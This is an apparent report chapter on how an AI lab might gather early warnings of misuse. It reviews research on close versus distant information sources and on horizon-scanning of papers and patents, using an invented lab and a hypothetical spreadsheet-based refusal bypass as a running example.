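The Swiss watch industry is another popular example, but a misleading one. Employment fell from 89,000 in 1970 to 33,000 in 1985, after Japanese companies began to mass-produce quartz watches, according to Commoncog's *How Swatch Saved the Swiss Watch Industry From The Quartz Crisis*. Yet the Swiss had seen quartz coming. They set up a joint research centre for electronic watches in 1962 and presented the world's first quartz watch prototype in 1967, according to Donzé (2019) in *Dynamics of Innovation in the Electronic Watch Industry*. The first joint production run, of 6,000 pieces, came only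 in 1972, and quartz watches still made up just 2% of Swiss watch exports in 1975.

Donzé attributes much of the difference to how the two industries were organised. In 1970 Switzerland had more than 1,600 watch companies with an average of 55 workers, while Japan had five with an average of 7,000. Japan had also been catching up before quartz, with the value of its production rising from 24% of Switzerland's in 1960 to 47% in 1969. The Swiss industry had built the prototype itself, so better outside monitoring would have done little to help it.

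*Customer Power, Strategic Investment, and the Failure of Leading Firms* (1996), by Clayton Christensen and Joseph Bower, describes a similar pattern in the American disk-drive industry. Engineers at the leading companies often built early versions of the smaller drives that later ruined their employers. Marketing staff showed the drives to their main customers, who made larger computers and had no use for them, so managers put the money elsewhere. New companies sold small drives to makers of small computers, improved the drives, and then took the older market as well.

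These customers described their needs honestly, but the company mistook their lack of interest for a sign that the technology didn't matter. A lab could make the same mistake if it dismissed the risk of poison recipes because its three largest business customers said they weren't worried about them. The company had received the warning but failed to escalate it, so monitoring more sources would not have fixed the problem.

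Brian Uzzi's *The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness* (1996) studies the risks of close ties more systematically. Uzzi interviewed people at 23 clothing firms in New York, then used data on the city's makers of better-quality dresses to see which went out of business. Firms with trusted partners were more likely to survive than firms that dealt with everyone at arm's length, but past a certain point, relying more on close partners lowered the chance of survival. This result favours a mixture of close and distant ties, although Uzzi measured survival rather than missed news, and a firm with only a few partners can also fail simply because one of them leaves.

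### Tracing where firms get their ideas

Patents cite the earlier patents they build on. Researchers use these citations to trace which firms learn from which, in much larger studies than interviews allow.

Rosenkopf and Nerkar (2001), in *Beyond local search*, studied patents on optical discs such as CDs. They sorted firms' searches by whether they went outside the firm and whether they went outside optical-disc technology, then measured how much later inventions built on the results. Searches that stayed inside the firm consistently had less impact. Searches of other companies' optical-disc work had the most impact on later optical-disc technology, while searches outside both the firm and the field had the most impact on other technologies.

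Nobody has shown that warnings behave like inventions, but if they do, a lab's best sources depend on which danger it is monitoring. The best sources on new ways around a model's refusals would be other AI developers and researchers. The lab would have to look outside AI for signs that amateurs are getting better at making poisons.

Rosenkopf and Almeida, in *Overcoming Local Search Through Alliances and Mobility* (2003), asked how firms learn from unfamiliar places. They paired each of 74 semiconductor start-ups founded in the 1980s with every other firm it might have learned from, which gave 13,986 pairs. For each pair, they counted the alliances and the inventors hired between the two firms up to 1989, and the patent citations from 1990 to 1995. The start-ups' 992 patents contained 4,560 citations to other firms in the study.

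Firms cited other firms more often when the two were in the same region or worked on similar technology. Hiring an inventor from another firm was associated with about 43% more citations to that firm, other things being equal. An alliance by itself made no clear difference.

The link between ties and citations varied with technological distance, which Rosenkopf and Almeida measured on a scale from 0, for two firms with identical patent profiles, to 1.4. Their full model implies that, at a distance of 0, one alliance or one hire was associated with fewer than half as many citations as no tie. At a distance of 1, an alliance was associated with about twice as many citations as no tie, and a hire with about four and a half times as many. Yet alliances were more than twice as likely between technologically similar firms as between dissimilar ones, and hires more than five times as likely.

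Labs hire from one another too. These figures suggest that a lab that wants to learn about poisons would learn more by hiring a toxicologist than by hiring another engineer from a rival. But the estimates for distant hires depend on few cases, because the study found only 121 moves. Similar firms may also have avoided citing each other for fear of lawsuits over trade secrets, which would make close ties look less useful than they were. And a citation shows only that a firm used some knowledge or that a patent examiner thought it relevant, so citations can't be used to identify warnings that never reached a firm.

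Firms can also learn from organisations they have no formal relationship with, through publications, conferences, consultants or competitors' products. Most outside monitoring is of this kind. In *How do different types of interorganizational ties matter in technological exploration?*, Su and Vanhaverbeke (2019) studied this kind of learning among makers of custom chips between 1987 and 2000. For each year, they mapped the alliances of the previous five years and identified cliques, or groups of densely linked firms. They then examined whether patents that cited none of a firm's own earlier work drew on the firm's partners or only on strangers.

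| A firm's alliances with | Learning from partners | Learning from strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Members of its own clique | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Members of another clique | More | No clear effect |
| Firms on the edge of the network, in no clique | No clear effect | More |

Su and Vanhaverbeke explain the bottom row by comparing partners to radar. A firm on the edge of the network may have little technology that its partner wants, but it can point the partner towards others that have more to offer. In AI, a small company that adapts models for hospitals might have little to teach a lab about models, but it could tell the lab about a toxicology group that no other lab has heard of.

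Firms with more patents also learned more from strangers. This makes sense, because a firm has to understand a stranger's work well enough to see that it matters. The study measured inventions, using 643 yearly observations of 75 firms in one industry (80 firms in the count given with the results). Firms that were already curious may have sought out both unusual partners and unusual ideas, so the partners may not have led to the ideas.

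### When close partners bring more news

*The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off* (2011), by Sinan Aral and Marshall Van Alstyne, challenges the assumption made so far that all contacts within a circle are equally useful to the lab. They analysed the email of an executive recruitment firm and measured how much new information each person received. People with more varied networks heard from more separate groups but exchanged less with each contact. A close colleague might repeat much of what the recruiter already knew and still pass on more new information in a week than an acquaintance who wrote twice a year.

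Aral and Van Alstyne expected close contacts to have the advantage when information goes out of date quickly, when there are many topics to cover, and when different groups know much the same things. Van Alstyne challenged the usual view of weak ties in an MIT Sloan Management Review interview, *Why Strong Ties Matter More In a Fast-Changing Environment*. Aral and Van Alstyne's study measured how new the content of the emails was and how productive the recruiters were, but it did not look for missed warnings. It also covered people at one firm, who had fewer reasons to keep secrets from one another than rival companies do.

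Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose relevant news is equally likely to start in any of six circles, and the lab has five contacts. Each close partner passes on 80% of the news from its own circle. If all five are close partners in the same circle, the lab hears almost all of that circle's news and none from the others, or about 17% of the total. If it instead has one close partner and a distant source in each of four other circles, the share it hears depends on how much the distant sources pass on.

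| Share of its circle's news that each distant source passes on | Share of all news the lab catches |
|---|---|
| 2% | 15% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 27% |
| 50% | 47% |

At 5% the two choices are equal, and below that the lab does better with close partners. A distant source is therefore useful only if its news reaches the lab. A contact the lab hasn't spoken to for three years probably falls below 5%, while a university group that publishes all its findings may be well above it, even if nobody at the lab has met its members.

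Nooteboom and Gilsing go further and argue that firms need dense networks with strong ties when they are exploring something new. New knowledge often consists of skills and hunches that nobody has written down, and people need long conversations to pass it on. They also need to trust each other, since either side could steal the idea. In a dense network, a cheat soon gets a bad reputation. Nooteboom and Gilsing support the argument with case studies of multimedia and biotechnology in the Netherlands, which trace how networks developed but don't examine whether anyone missed a threat.

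Nooteboom and Gilsing's argument is compatible with the one about weak ties, because finding out that some knowledge exists is different from learning to use it. They credit this distinction to Morten Hansen, whose *The Search-Transfer Problem* (1999) studied 120 product-development projects at a large electronics company. Weak ties between divisions shortened projects when the knowledge was simple, but lengthened them when it was complex. The fact that instructions hidden in spreadsheets can get past refusals is simple enough for a lab to learn from a stranger's summary. To find out why the trick works on some models and fails on others, the lab may need several long calls with the people who discovered it.

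The largest study of firms, *The strength of weak and strong ties* (Abbasiharofteh, Kinne and Krüger, 2021), also found benefits from both kinds of tie. It mapped relationships among more than 600,000 German firms using links between their websites, and used a machine-learning model to estimate from the sites' text how innovative each firm was. Strong ties were associated with more innovation when they connected firms with very different knowledge, and weak ties when they connected firms in different regions. Firms with both of these types of tie were more innovative than firms with other combinations.

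In that study, a tie counts as strong if it belongs to a clique, regardless of how often the firms talk, so the result doesn't show how much frequent contact is worth. The study also shows only what correlated with innovation at one point in time. Innovative firms may attract a wider range of partners, or they may have better websites.

Only the research on LinkedIn tested cause and effect on a large scale. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (2022), by Karthik Rajkumar, Guillaume Saint-Jacques and colleagues, used experiments in which LinkedIn randomly varied the new contacts it recommended. Over five years, the experiments involved more than 20 million people, who formed about two billion new connections and took 600,000 new jobs. Weaker ties led to more job moves than strong ones. When the researchers measured strength by the number of mutual contacts, moderately weak ties helped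 most, and extremely weak ones helped less.

Weak ties were also more useful in industries that rely more on digital technology. This finding doesn't apply directly to AI warnings, because a job lead is an unusual kind of news. The person who hears it knows at once that it matters and has every reason to act, whereas a faint sign of danger is harder to recognise as important and gives people less reason to act. The experiments are good evidence that weak ties carry useful information between circles, but much weaker evidence that an organisation would recognise a warning that came the same way.

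### What applies to an AI lab

None of these studies compared which warnings reached firms with close partners and which reached firms with wider networks. Most measured inventions, survival, productivity or jobs. The case for distant sources therefore rests largely on the argument that close partners share many of the same contacts, which is hard to dispute, and on evidence that other useful information travels through distant ones. This is enough to justify adding distant sources, but not giving up close ones.

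In some ways, close partners should be especially useful in AI, because news goes out of date quickly and much of it is technical. When a weakness appears at another lab first, the staff there may know details they will not publish for months. An evaluator that tests several labs' models can see patterns that no single lab can.

But a lab's close partners are less free to talk than the colleagues in the recruitment firm that Aral and Van Alstyne studied. A rival may not want to admit that its safeguards failed. A cloud company has to protect its customers' confidentiality, and an evaluator may have promised each lab to keep its results private. Labs can loosen some of these restrictions through agreements to share information, but until they do, frequent contact is a poor measure of how much important news a partner shares.

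Distant sources also take less effort for a lab to maintain than the weak ties in Granovetter's theory, which were with people who expect an occasional call or favour. A lab can follow several hundred sources, such as research papers and public incident records, without maintaining a relationship with anyone, although somebody still has to sort what arrives.

The choice of sources also depends on the kind of danger. Most people in a lab's close circle work on AI, so they are likely to hear about a new attack on models within days. They are much less likely to hear that poison-control centres are getting odd calls, or that fraud investigators keep coming across the same cloned voice. The argument for distant sources is strongest for dangers like these, because more contact with another lab won't bring in news that the other lab doesn't have.

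Choosing sources is more awkward for a regulator because its most frequent contacts are often the companies it oversees, which know the most but have an interest in what it hears. If the EU's AI Office spoke to all the large labs every week, it would know a lot about what the labs had noticed and were willing to discuss, but it would need academics, hospitals, police forces and smaller companies to find out about the rest.

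### What to ask of each

Close partners are best for questions that need detail and trust. After reading the spreadsheet paper, the lab might ask a rival it works closely with whether the trick also works on the rival's model, which repairs the rival has tried, and how many harmless files those repairs blocked by mistake. The rival would probably not tell a stranger these things.

It is better to ask each partner such questions separately, before they have discussed the matter with each other. Three independent reports of the same problem are much better evidence than three reports from partners who heard about it in the same meeting. The lab should also ask where each partner first learned of the problem, since all three may have read the same blog post.

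A lab can also usefully ask a partner, "What have you heard lately from someone we don't know?" This treats the partner as radar, in Su and Vanhaverbeke's sense. If a partner can never answer, it probably has the same contacts as the lab. A partner that regularly brings such news is worth keeping even if its own work is of little interest.

The lab uses distant sources mainly to learn that something exists. To choose them, it can take each question on its watch list and ask who would notice first. For "How might somebody get our model to help with a poison?", that might include toxicologists, emergency doctors, police laboratories, chemistry teachers and people who swap tricks in online forums, some of them in languages nobody at the lab reads. One good source in each of these groups will usually add more than a fifth contact in the AI industry would.

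The LinkedIn result suggests that the best distant sources may be only moderately distant. A hospital pharmacist who has read a little about chatbots can tell the lab which odd case might matter, while one who has never used a chatbot might not connect the same case with AI. The lab can help by sending such people a one-page description of what it is looking for.

When a distant source produces something promising, the lab often has to work closely with that source for a while. If its engineers can't reproduce a university's result from the paper, they should call the research group, share their own test results and perhaps pay one of its members to visit for a fortnight. Most of these relationships can then lapse. For topics that keep coming up, Rosenkopf and Almeida's results are a reason to hire someone from the other field.

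### Auditing the source list

A varied list of sources can still be repetitive, because a newsletter, an evaluator and two rival labs may all be passing on the same few papers. To check for this, a lab can keep a six-month log of every item that proved worth investigating. For each item, the log should show every source that reported it, which one reported it first, and where the news originally came from. Suppose the hypothetical lab does this and logs 16 items.

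| Source | Items brought | Brought first | Brought by no other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival lab A | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Rival lab B | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Evaluator | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Cloud company | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Sites for new papers | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Hobbyist's blog | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Poison-control centre | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two rival labs supplied the most items, but the lab would have learned of all of them anyway. The poison-control centre supplied only one item in six months, but no other source had it, so cutting the source with the fewest items would be a mistake.

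The lab can measure the overlap between two sources by dividing the number of items both supplied by the number that at least one supplied. The rival labs had seven items in common, and each supplied one that the other didn't, so their overlap is 7 out of 9, or 78%. Neither has any overlap with the poison-control centre.

Although each rival has a zero in the last column, the lab could drop only one of them without missing anything, because four of the items they both reported came from no other source. The lab should therefore remove one source at a time and recount after each removal. It should also check which source reported each item first. Without lab A, the lab would still have heard about all 16 items, but about four of them later. When a repair takes eight weeks, that lost lead time could matter more than the duplicate reports.

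The lab can also use the log to estimate roughly how many items it is missing, with a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Here, eight items came from lab A and six from the sites for new papers, with two in common. If the two sources were independent, there would be about 8 × 6 ÷ 2 = 24 items in total, so the lab would have missed around eight.

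With such small numbers, the estimate could easily be far off. It is also likely to be too low if the staff at lab A read the same papers, since that increases the overlap. For example, the two rival labs' figures give an estimate of 8 × 8 ÷ 7, or about nine items in total, when the log already contains 16. A lab relying on two sources that usually report the same items could wrongly conclude that it has seen nearly everything.

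A lab can't find a community that none of its sources belongs to by comparing those sources. It needs a retrospective review like the one that turned up the hobbyist's blog. It can also mark each question on its watch list for which all the sources work in AI, and look for its next source on those questions. To make time for the new source, it can spend less time following one of the two rivals that keep reporting the same news.

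## Searching research papers and patents

In the invented lab's log, the sites for new papers supplied six of the 16 useful items and had five of them before any other source. Researchers publish early and in detail, and a lab can read their work without knowing them personally. A lab searches this literature for two purposes, and a method that works well for one can be useless for the other. The first is to find a particular paper, such as the one on instructions hidden in spreadsheets, as soon as it appears. The second is to notice when a topic that used to get three papers a year starts getting 40, even if no single paper looks alarming.

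### From a question to a short list

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tracks growing topics on a large scale. Its latest list, *Weak signals in Science and Technologies* (Eulaerts, Grabowska and Bergamini, 2025), describes 221 early-stage technologies found by using software to analyse papers and patents. Health services run narrower scans for new drugs and devices, as Schmidt and colleagues do at the NIHR Innovation Observatory, a British research centre. Both organisations follow much the same steps, and an AI lab can copy most of them.

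The team first writes down its question and what would count as relevant. Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, consider this the step where AI helps least, because it depends on an organisation's goals and values. In April 2024, they asked Microsoft's Copilot chatbot which weak signals give early warning of an outbreak, then which might predict spread beyond the first outbreak. The two answers were nearly identical. Chatbots have improved a great deal since, but someone still has to check whether the suggested signals fit the question.

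The question "How might somebody get our model to help with a poison?" is too broad for a search box, so the lab breaks it into groups of search terms. One group names the system (language model, chatbot, assistant), another the attack (jailbreak, bypass, refusal, hidden instruction), and a third the route (file, attachment, spreadsheet). A search that requires a term from each group would have found the spreadsheet paper, but only if somebody had already thought of files as a route. The lab therefore also searches without the third group. This returns far more irrelevant papers, but it is the only version likely to find a route nobody has thought of.

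Eulaerts and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of peer-reviewed papers, and Patstat, the European Patent Office's database. Both are orderly but slow. The papers ran only to June 2023 and the report came out in 2025, so the newest papers were already at least a year and a half old. The report lists large language models as an early-stage technology, more than two years after the release of ChatGPT. That delay may be tolerable for research policy, the list's intended use, but not for a lab that needs to start an eight-week repair.

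The Innovation Observatory chooses which sources to search by how soon a technology is likely to arrive. For distant technologies, its analysts search patents, press releases, funding calls and registrations of early trials. They rely on peer-reviewed papers mostly for technologies that are about to arrive. By the same logic, a lab should search code repositories, lists of newly funded projects and preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review. A grant announcement may describe an experiment a year before a paper does.

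Several searches on one question will return many of the same items. For news, Schmidt and colleagues built SCANAR, a tool that takes a list of queries, collects up to 100 Google News results for each, and merges the duplicates. It also counts the duplicates, because an article found by several queries is more likely to be relevant. Before SCANAR, analysts judged articles on screen, one query at a time, and copied out only those they wanted. SCANAR also keeps the rejected articles, so an analyst who later learns of a missed technology can check whether the search missed it or an analyst rejected it. A lab that kept such records could also show the AI Office what it had searched.

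Duplicate papers are harder to spot because a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article may report the same experiment under three titles. If the lab counts all three, a single finding looks like a small trend.

Someone then screens the results by reading titles and abstracts, and software groups the remaining papers by topic. For their BackTrend test of weak-signal detection, Zhou and colleagues had a language model extract up to two topics from each abstract. They converted each topic label into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then merged labels with a similarity of at least 0.85, where 1 means identical. A lower threshold would merge unrelated ideas, and a higher one would split a single idea into groups that each look too small to matter.

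Once the papers are grouped, the team can see which groups are growing. Eulaerts and colleagues use a measure called activeness, the share of all documents on a topic since 1996 that appeared in 2021–2023. If 150 of a topic's 200 documents are from those three years, its activeness is 75%. Reconfigurable intelligent surfaces, panels that steer radio signals, scored 95% even though they had been researched for more than two decades. Activeness is easy to compute, but it doesn't measure how obscure a topic is. A topic with 10,000 papers can score as high as one with 20, which may help explain why large language models appeared on a list of weak signals.

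Finally, the team gives experts a short list to judge, though its length is partly a matter of taste. The first edition of the Joint Research Centre's *Weak signals in Science and Technologies* listed 257 signals in 2019. The 2020 edition listed only 75, plus four clusters. The drop probably reflects changes in method and coverage more than changes in the world. For the European Innovation Council's *EIC Tech report 2026*, programme managers and outside experts reduced the number to 25. A lab's experts could realistically look at five or ten papers a week, each with a sentence on why it might matter.

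### How much reading software saves

Screening takes most of the time, so Schmidt and colleagues built a second tool, AIDOC, to put the records most likely to be relevant first. An analyst marks at least three relevant records, and the software ranks the rest by how similar their text is to up to ten relevant records. The analyst then reads from the top, marks more relevant records, and runs the ranking again.

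They tested AIDOC by simulation on twelve completed horizon scans and four sets of papers from published reviews, where people had already read every record. The table gives the share of records an analyst could have left unread after finding 95% of the relevant ones, minus the 5% that reading in random order would also save. In the right-hand column, the ranking also uses a conventional text classifier and a language model's yes-or-no label for each record.

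| Scan | Saved by similarity ranking | Saved with both additions |
|---|---|---|
| Funding calls on women's health | 56% | 86% |
| Trials of AI technologies in health | 56% | 76% |
| News on health screening | 35% | 49% |
| News on quantum technologies | Under 1% | 29% |
| Trials of rare and repurposed medicines | 7% | 3% |
| Average of all 16 | 42% | 50% |

Schmidt and colleagues report a headline saving of about 65%, but the averages in their own tables are lower, at 50% on the same measure and 60% on a related one. Even 50% is optimistic for a live scan, because the analyst can't know when they have found 95% of the relevant records. With a statistical rule for when it is safe to stop, the average saving fell to 20%. At that rate, a lab with 1,000 abstracts to read at a minute each would save a little over three hours out of nearly 17. That saving is still worthwhile, although nobody timed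 real analysts.

The software did poorly on the rare medicines because the records lacked information that analysts had needed to look up elsewhere before deciding. In the quantum scan, the vaguest and most distant items, which are the most like weak signals, caused most of the errors. When Schmidt and colleagues removed them, the saving rose from 29% to 50%. Software that ranks by similarity is good at finding more of what the analyst already considers relevant, so it could easily place a report of an unfamiliar kind of danger near the bottom. A lab that uses such a tool should also read a random sample of the low-ranked records every week.

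### Measuring growth from a low base

A count of papers on a topic can rise simply because researchers are publishing more of everything. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a share. For a candidate idea *c* within a broader topic *M*, the frequency in year *y* is

f(y) = n(y) ÷ N(y)

where n(y) is the number of papers on the idea that year and N(y) is the number of papers on the whole topic. They leave out survey papers, because one survey mentions many ideas and would inflate the count for all of them.

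In the data on federated reinforcement learning, a way for several machines to learn from trial and error without pooling their data, the best candidate appeared in 6 of 372 papers in 2023 and 9 of 533 in 2024. The count rose by half, but the share barely moved, from 1.61% to 1.69%. The change in share is also very uncertain because the counts are so small. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of more than 60% to almost a tripling.

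A candidate has to pass four tests on its yearly shares from 2019 to 2024. The right-hand column shows them applied to Zhou and colleagues' example, retrieval-augmented language models, which look up documents before they answer. With the 2023 share set at 100, the idea's shares from 2019 to 2024 were 3, 17, 25, 45, 100 and 295.

| Test | What the candidate must do | Retrieval-augmented models |
|---|---|---|
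| Growth | Fit a rising exponential curve from some starting year up to 2023 | Pass: the share multiplies by about 2.2 a year |
| Faintness | Before the starting year, never exceed the starting year's share or 60% of the 2023 share, whichever is higher | Pass: the best starting year is 2019, so there is nothing earlier to check |
| Persistence | For a method, never lose more than 20% of its share from one year to the next, ignoring falls after a year with one paper or none; for a problem, end 2023 at 80% or more of its peak since the starting year | Pass: the share never falls |
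| Confirmation | Reach at least 1.2 times its earlier peak in 2024 | Pass: 2.95 times |

Zhou and colleagues apply the growth test by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the share, since steady exponential growth looks straight on that scale. They try each starting year from 2019 to 2022 and keep the one with the best score. The score also reflects how closely the points follow the line and how many years show a rise, but a candidate passes with any score above zero. This makes the test fairly lenient, and a few scattered papers can be enough to pass it.

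The 2024 figure needs some care because Zhou and colleagues changed how they count papers. Up to 2023, they counted papers whose abstracts matched the idea, but for 2024 they counted papers that cited one of the idea's early papers. They switched because researchers often rename an idea as it matures, and citations follow the work under its new name. But people also cite famous papers in passing. One idea with only a single paper behind it, from 2023, showed a tenfold "rise" because 18 papers cited that paper a year later. So the 2.95 doesn't mean that work on retrieval-augmented models tripled in a year.

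Contrastive pretraining, in which a model learns to tell similar examples from different ones, shows how a clear rise can mislead. In research on self-supervised convolutional networks, an older design for processing images, the method grew from one paper in 2019 to 65 in 2023, or 11% of that year's papers. In 2024 the count fell to 7 out of 664, because researchers had moved the method to transformers, a newer design that the collection did not cover. Zhou and colleagues point out that a forecaster at the end of 2023 would have wrongly named it as a rising idea, at least in that field.

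Only the confirmation test is certain to catch such a case, and it needs data from the following year. A lab that scans in December can apply the other three tests immediately, but it then faces Ansoff's trade-off between acting on a less certain signal and losing a year of lead time while it waits for confirmation.

### What BackTrend shows about live scanning

Zhou and colleagues applied this method to 25 AI topics from the Joint Research Centre's 2024 list. They extracted 133,426 candidate ideas from about 278,000 papers, and 125 passed all four tests. Two researchers examined each of the 125 and kept 66, about one in 2,000 of the original candidates. They rejected the other 59, almost all because of their growth pattern, and 44 of those had a year in the middle with no papers.

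Zhou and colleagues used these 66 signals to score seven AI systems, some of which could search the literature. They gave each system a topic and asked it to name at least ten early ideas behind that topic, using only evidence up to the end of 2023. DeepSeek-R1-0528 had the highest F1 score, at 10.1%. Its ten most confident answers for each list covered 18.5% of the signals on average, also the best result.

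F1 combines precision, the share of a system's answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct answers that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The answer key had only about two signals for each list of ten or more, so a system that named ten ideas and found both of the right ones would have a precision of 20%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 33%. Coverage is a fairer guide because extra answers don't lower it, but by that measure the best system still missed more than four-fifths of the signals.

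Both scores may be somewhat too low. When two people judged 100 of the answers that had been counted as wrong, one considered 57% of them plausible early signals and the other 49%. The scores could also be too high, because some models had probably learned during training what happened after 2023, and Zhou and colleagues could only instruct them not to use it. Stronger models were available by late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what a newer model could do.

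Two other results are more useful for designing a scan. More searching did not always help. One system covered 6.6% of the signals with no searches, 18.2% with up to eight rounds, and 10.4% with no limit. The systems also always gave an answer, producing about six signals per list even for the seven of the 25 topics that had no confirmed signals. A lab that asks a model for emerging dangers every week can therefore expect to get some even when there are none.

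The test differs from live scanning in ways that make it easier and less relevant. Every system was given a topic already known to have become important, whereas a live scanner has to find such topics. All 25 topics had succeeded, so the test cannot measure how often a scanner would raise a false alarm about a fashionable topic that later faded. The test also does not show that counting papers works, because Zhou and colleagues used the counts to set the correct answers and left older statistical methods out of the comparison.

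Eulaerts and colleagues call all 25 topics weak signals, while Zhou and colleagues treat them as mature. This fits van Veen and Ortt's view that whether a signal is weak depends on the observer. For example, machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model, may be new to a ministry but very familiar to an AI researcher.

For a lab, the greatest limitation is that it takes several papers to measure growth. All 66 confirmed signals had papers in at least two years before 2024. In the five topics where no candidate passed the four tests, 86–92% of candidates had papers in only one year, and at the end of 2023 nothing in the record distinguished the few that later rose from the rest. The spreadsheet paper would be one of these single-year candidates. Growth tracking could show the lab over a few years that attacks through files were becoming a field, but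 the lab needs the question-led search to find the first paper and a person to see that it matters.

### What patents add

Patents make public the knowledge behind an invention, as Kneeland, Schilling and Aharonson (2020) note in *Exploring Uncharted Territory*. A patent application has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. It also names the inventors and usually the company, and its claims set out what the owner wants to stop others from doing. Papers give better evidence that something works, since a patent applicant may describe examples that nobody has tried, but a company may well patent a machine it would never write a paper about. Patent offices sort applications by technical class, so a search by class can find an invention whose owner has given it an unfamiliar name.

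The main drawback of patents is delay. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after the first filing. Google filed its first application on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in May 2017. *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper describing it, appeared as a preprint that June, but the US patent office did not publish the application until November 2018. Anyone who relied on patents would have learned of the design 17 months after readers of preprints. In the spreadsheet case, criminals start using the trick twelve weeks after the paper, so a patent application would be published too late to help.

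Some applications stay hidden longer. In the United States, an applicant who does not file abroad can ask the patent office to keep the application private until it grants the patent. Governments can also order secrecy for inventions that affect national security, which probably include some of the most dangerous ones. And a company can keep an invention as a trade secret instead of patenting it.

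AI labs have good reasons to keep their methods secret instead of patenting them. Much of what they know is about training data and running very large training jobs, and a lab would struggle to prove that a rival had copied a method inside the rival's own data centre. Google files patents across its whole business, but OpenAI and Anthropic have few compared with the amount of research they do. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about what a lab is working on from a lack of filings.

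Patent filings can also mislead, because companies often file defensively, to stop someone else from patenting the same thing or to have something to bargain with if a rival sues. OpenAI has pledged to use its patents only defensively. A patent on a voice-cloning method shows that a company considered the method worth the legal fees, but the company may have no plans to use it.

Patents are most useful for physical technology outside AI. If the invented lab wants to know whether amateurs are getting better at making poisons, it could monitor filings for small automated chemistry machines, which their makers have good reason to patent. A search every three months is enough, because filings are already 18 months old when they become public. The search needs to be narrow, because even a filter for unusual inventions returns many patents. Kneeland and colleagues looked for US patents whose combination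 of technical classes was at least two steps away from that of any earlier patent. These made up 7.88% of the successful applications from 1990 to 2000, or about 11,000 a year.

### Whether patents predict anything

Researchers have had some success using patents to estimate how fast a technology improves. In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) studied 30 technologies whose performance over time was known and found that a technology tended to improve faster when its patents were central in the network of citations between patents. In *Technological improvement rate predictions for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2021) applied the method to 1,757 areas of technology that cover about 97% of US patents. Their estimates range from 1.9% to 228.8% a year, and most of the fastest-improving areas are in software.

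Estimates like these could help a lab decide what to watch. If equipment that amateurs could misuse is improving by 5% a year, a review every few years may be enough. At 50% a year, the lab should check much more often. But for nearly all of the 1,757 areas, nobody has checked the estimate against measured performance. An average rate also gives no warning of a particular invention.

In *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (November 2026), Tao, Thelwall and colleagues tested whether language models can predict if later patents will cite a paper, based on its abstract and details such as its authors and funding. They gave three models 107,615 biotechnology papers from 1980 to 2015 and compared the models' scores with the number of patents that had cited each paper. Because patent citations were the measure of impact, the study tests how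 well the models judge papers, not how useful patents are as a warning.

GPT-5-mini made the best predictions when it estimated a paper's impact ten years after publication. Papers it scored highly were 10.6 times as likely as randomly chosen ones to be among those with the most patent citations, but it gave high scores to only 56% of the most-cited papers. A broader scoring method, which rated features such as how easy the work would be to put into practice, identified 89% of the most-cited papers but also selected many more that had little impact. A lab could use the broad method if it feared missing important papers, or the narrow one if its experts had time for only a few.

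The scores were much less reliable for individual papers than for whole fields. Across fields, the average score and the average number of patent citations had a rank correlation of 0.895, where 1 is perfect agreement. For papers within a single field, the highest correlation was about 0.49, in pharmacology. The models also gave fairly high scores to papers from some sources that patents hardly ever cite, perhaps because those papers used technical vocabulary and discussed applications.

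All these papers were at least ten years old, and a model's training data may have included information about which ones became famous. Tao and colleagues say that only a test on new papers could show whether the method works as a forecast. Patent citations measure usefulness to inventors, which is only loosely related to danger. A paper on a new way around a model's refusals could be very dangerous and never be cited in a patent.

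### Too many papers

arXiv, the preprint server where many AI researchers post their work, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly twice as many as two years earlier. It covers physics, mathematics and other subjects as well as AI. Still, reading every title and abstract at a minute each would take about 670 hours a month, or the full working time of four people.

From 1 October, the server limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), calls the limit a stopgap response to AI and says moderators were seeing more thin, narrow papers. Submissions still rose, to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026).

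For a lab, papers that add little are probably a greater problem than the total number of papers. A good search excludes most physics papers, but not minor variations on a known attack, which contain all the right search terms. Screening software won't help much either, since these papers closely resemble the ones the analyst marked as relevant. The team can save time by grouping near-identical papers and reading one or two from each group, though it should keep the others in case one reports that the attack works on a new kind of model.

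Rising volume also distorts trends. If the total number of papers doubles in two years, a topic whose share stays the same will double too, which is why Zhou and colleagues divide by the total. The cap also affects counts, because a researcher with a third finding in one month has to find another submitter, wait until the next month or post it elsewhere. A lab that compares counts from before and after the cap may mistake the cap's effect for a change in interest. The lab should also follow the blogs and code repositories where some of this work may now appear first.

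### How a search goes wrong

When researchers rename a topic, a search for the old name returns fewer and fewer papers, and the danger seems to fade. Newer papers still cite the early ones, so the lab can use citations to find the new name. Every few months, it can check which newer papers cite the ten most useful ones it has found, and add any new terms to its searches. The same check can find a topic that has moved to a neighbouring field. Zhou and colleagues found one method that looked like noise within federated deep learning, with yearly counts of 0, 0, 1, 0 and 3. In the broader literature on federated learning, its counts were 0, 0, 0, 1 and 3, and they accepted it as a signal.

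Hype causes the opposite error, in which a topic seems to be growing because people are talking about it. One sign is that the number of papers rises faster than the number of independent groups with new results. Another is that nearly all the citations are to one famous paper. In one apparent trend that Zhou and colleagues examined, all 29 citations in 2024 were to a single paper from 2022. The lab can check a growing topic by picking five papers at random and counting how many report a new experiment.

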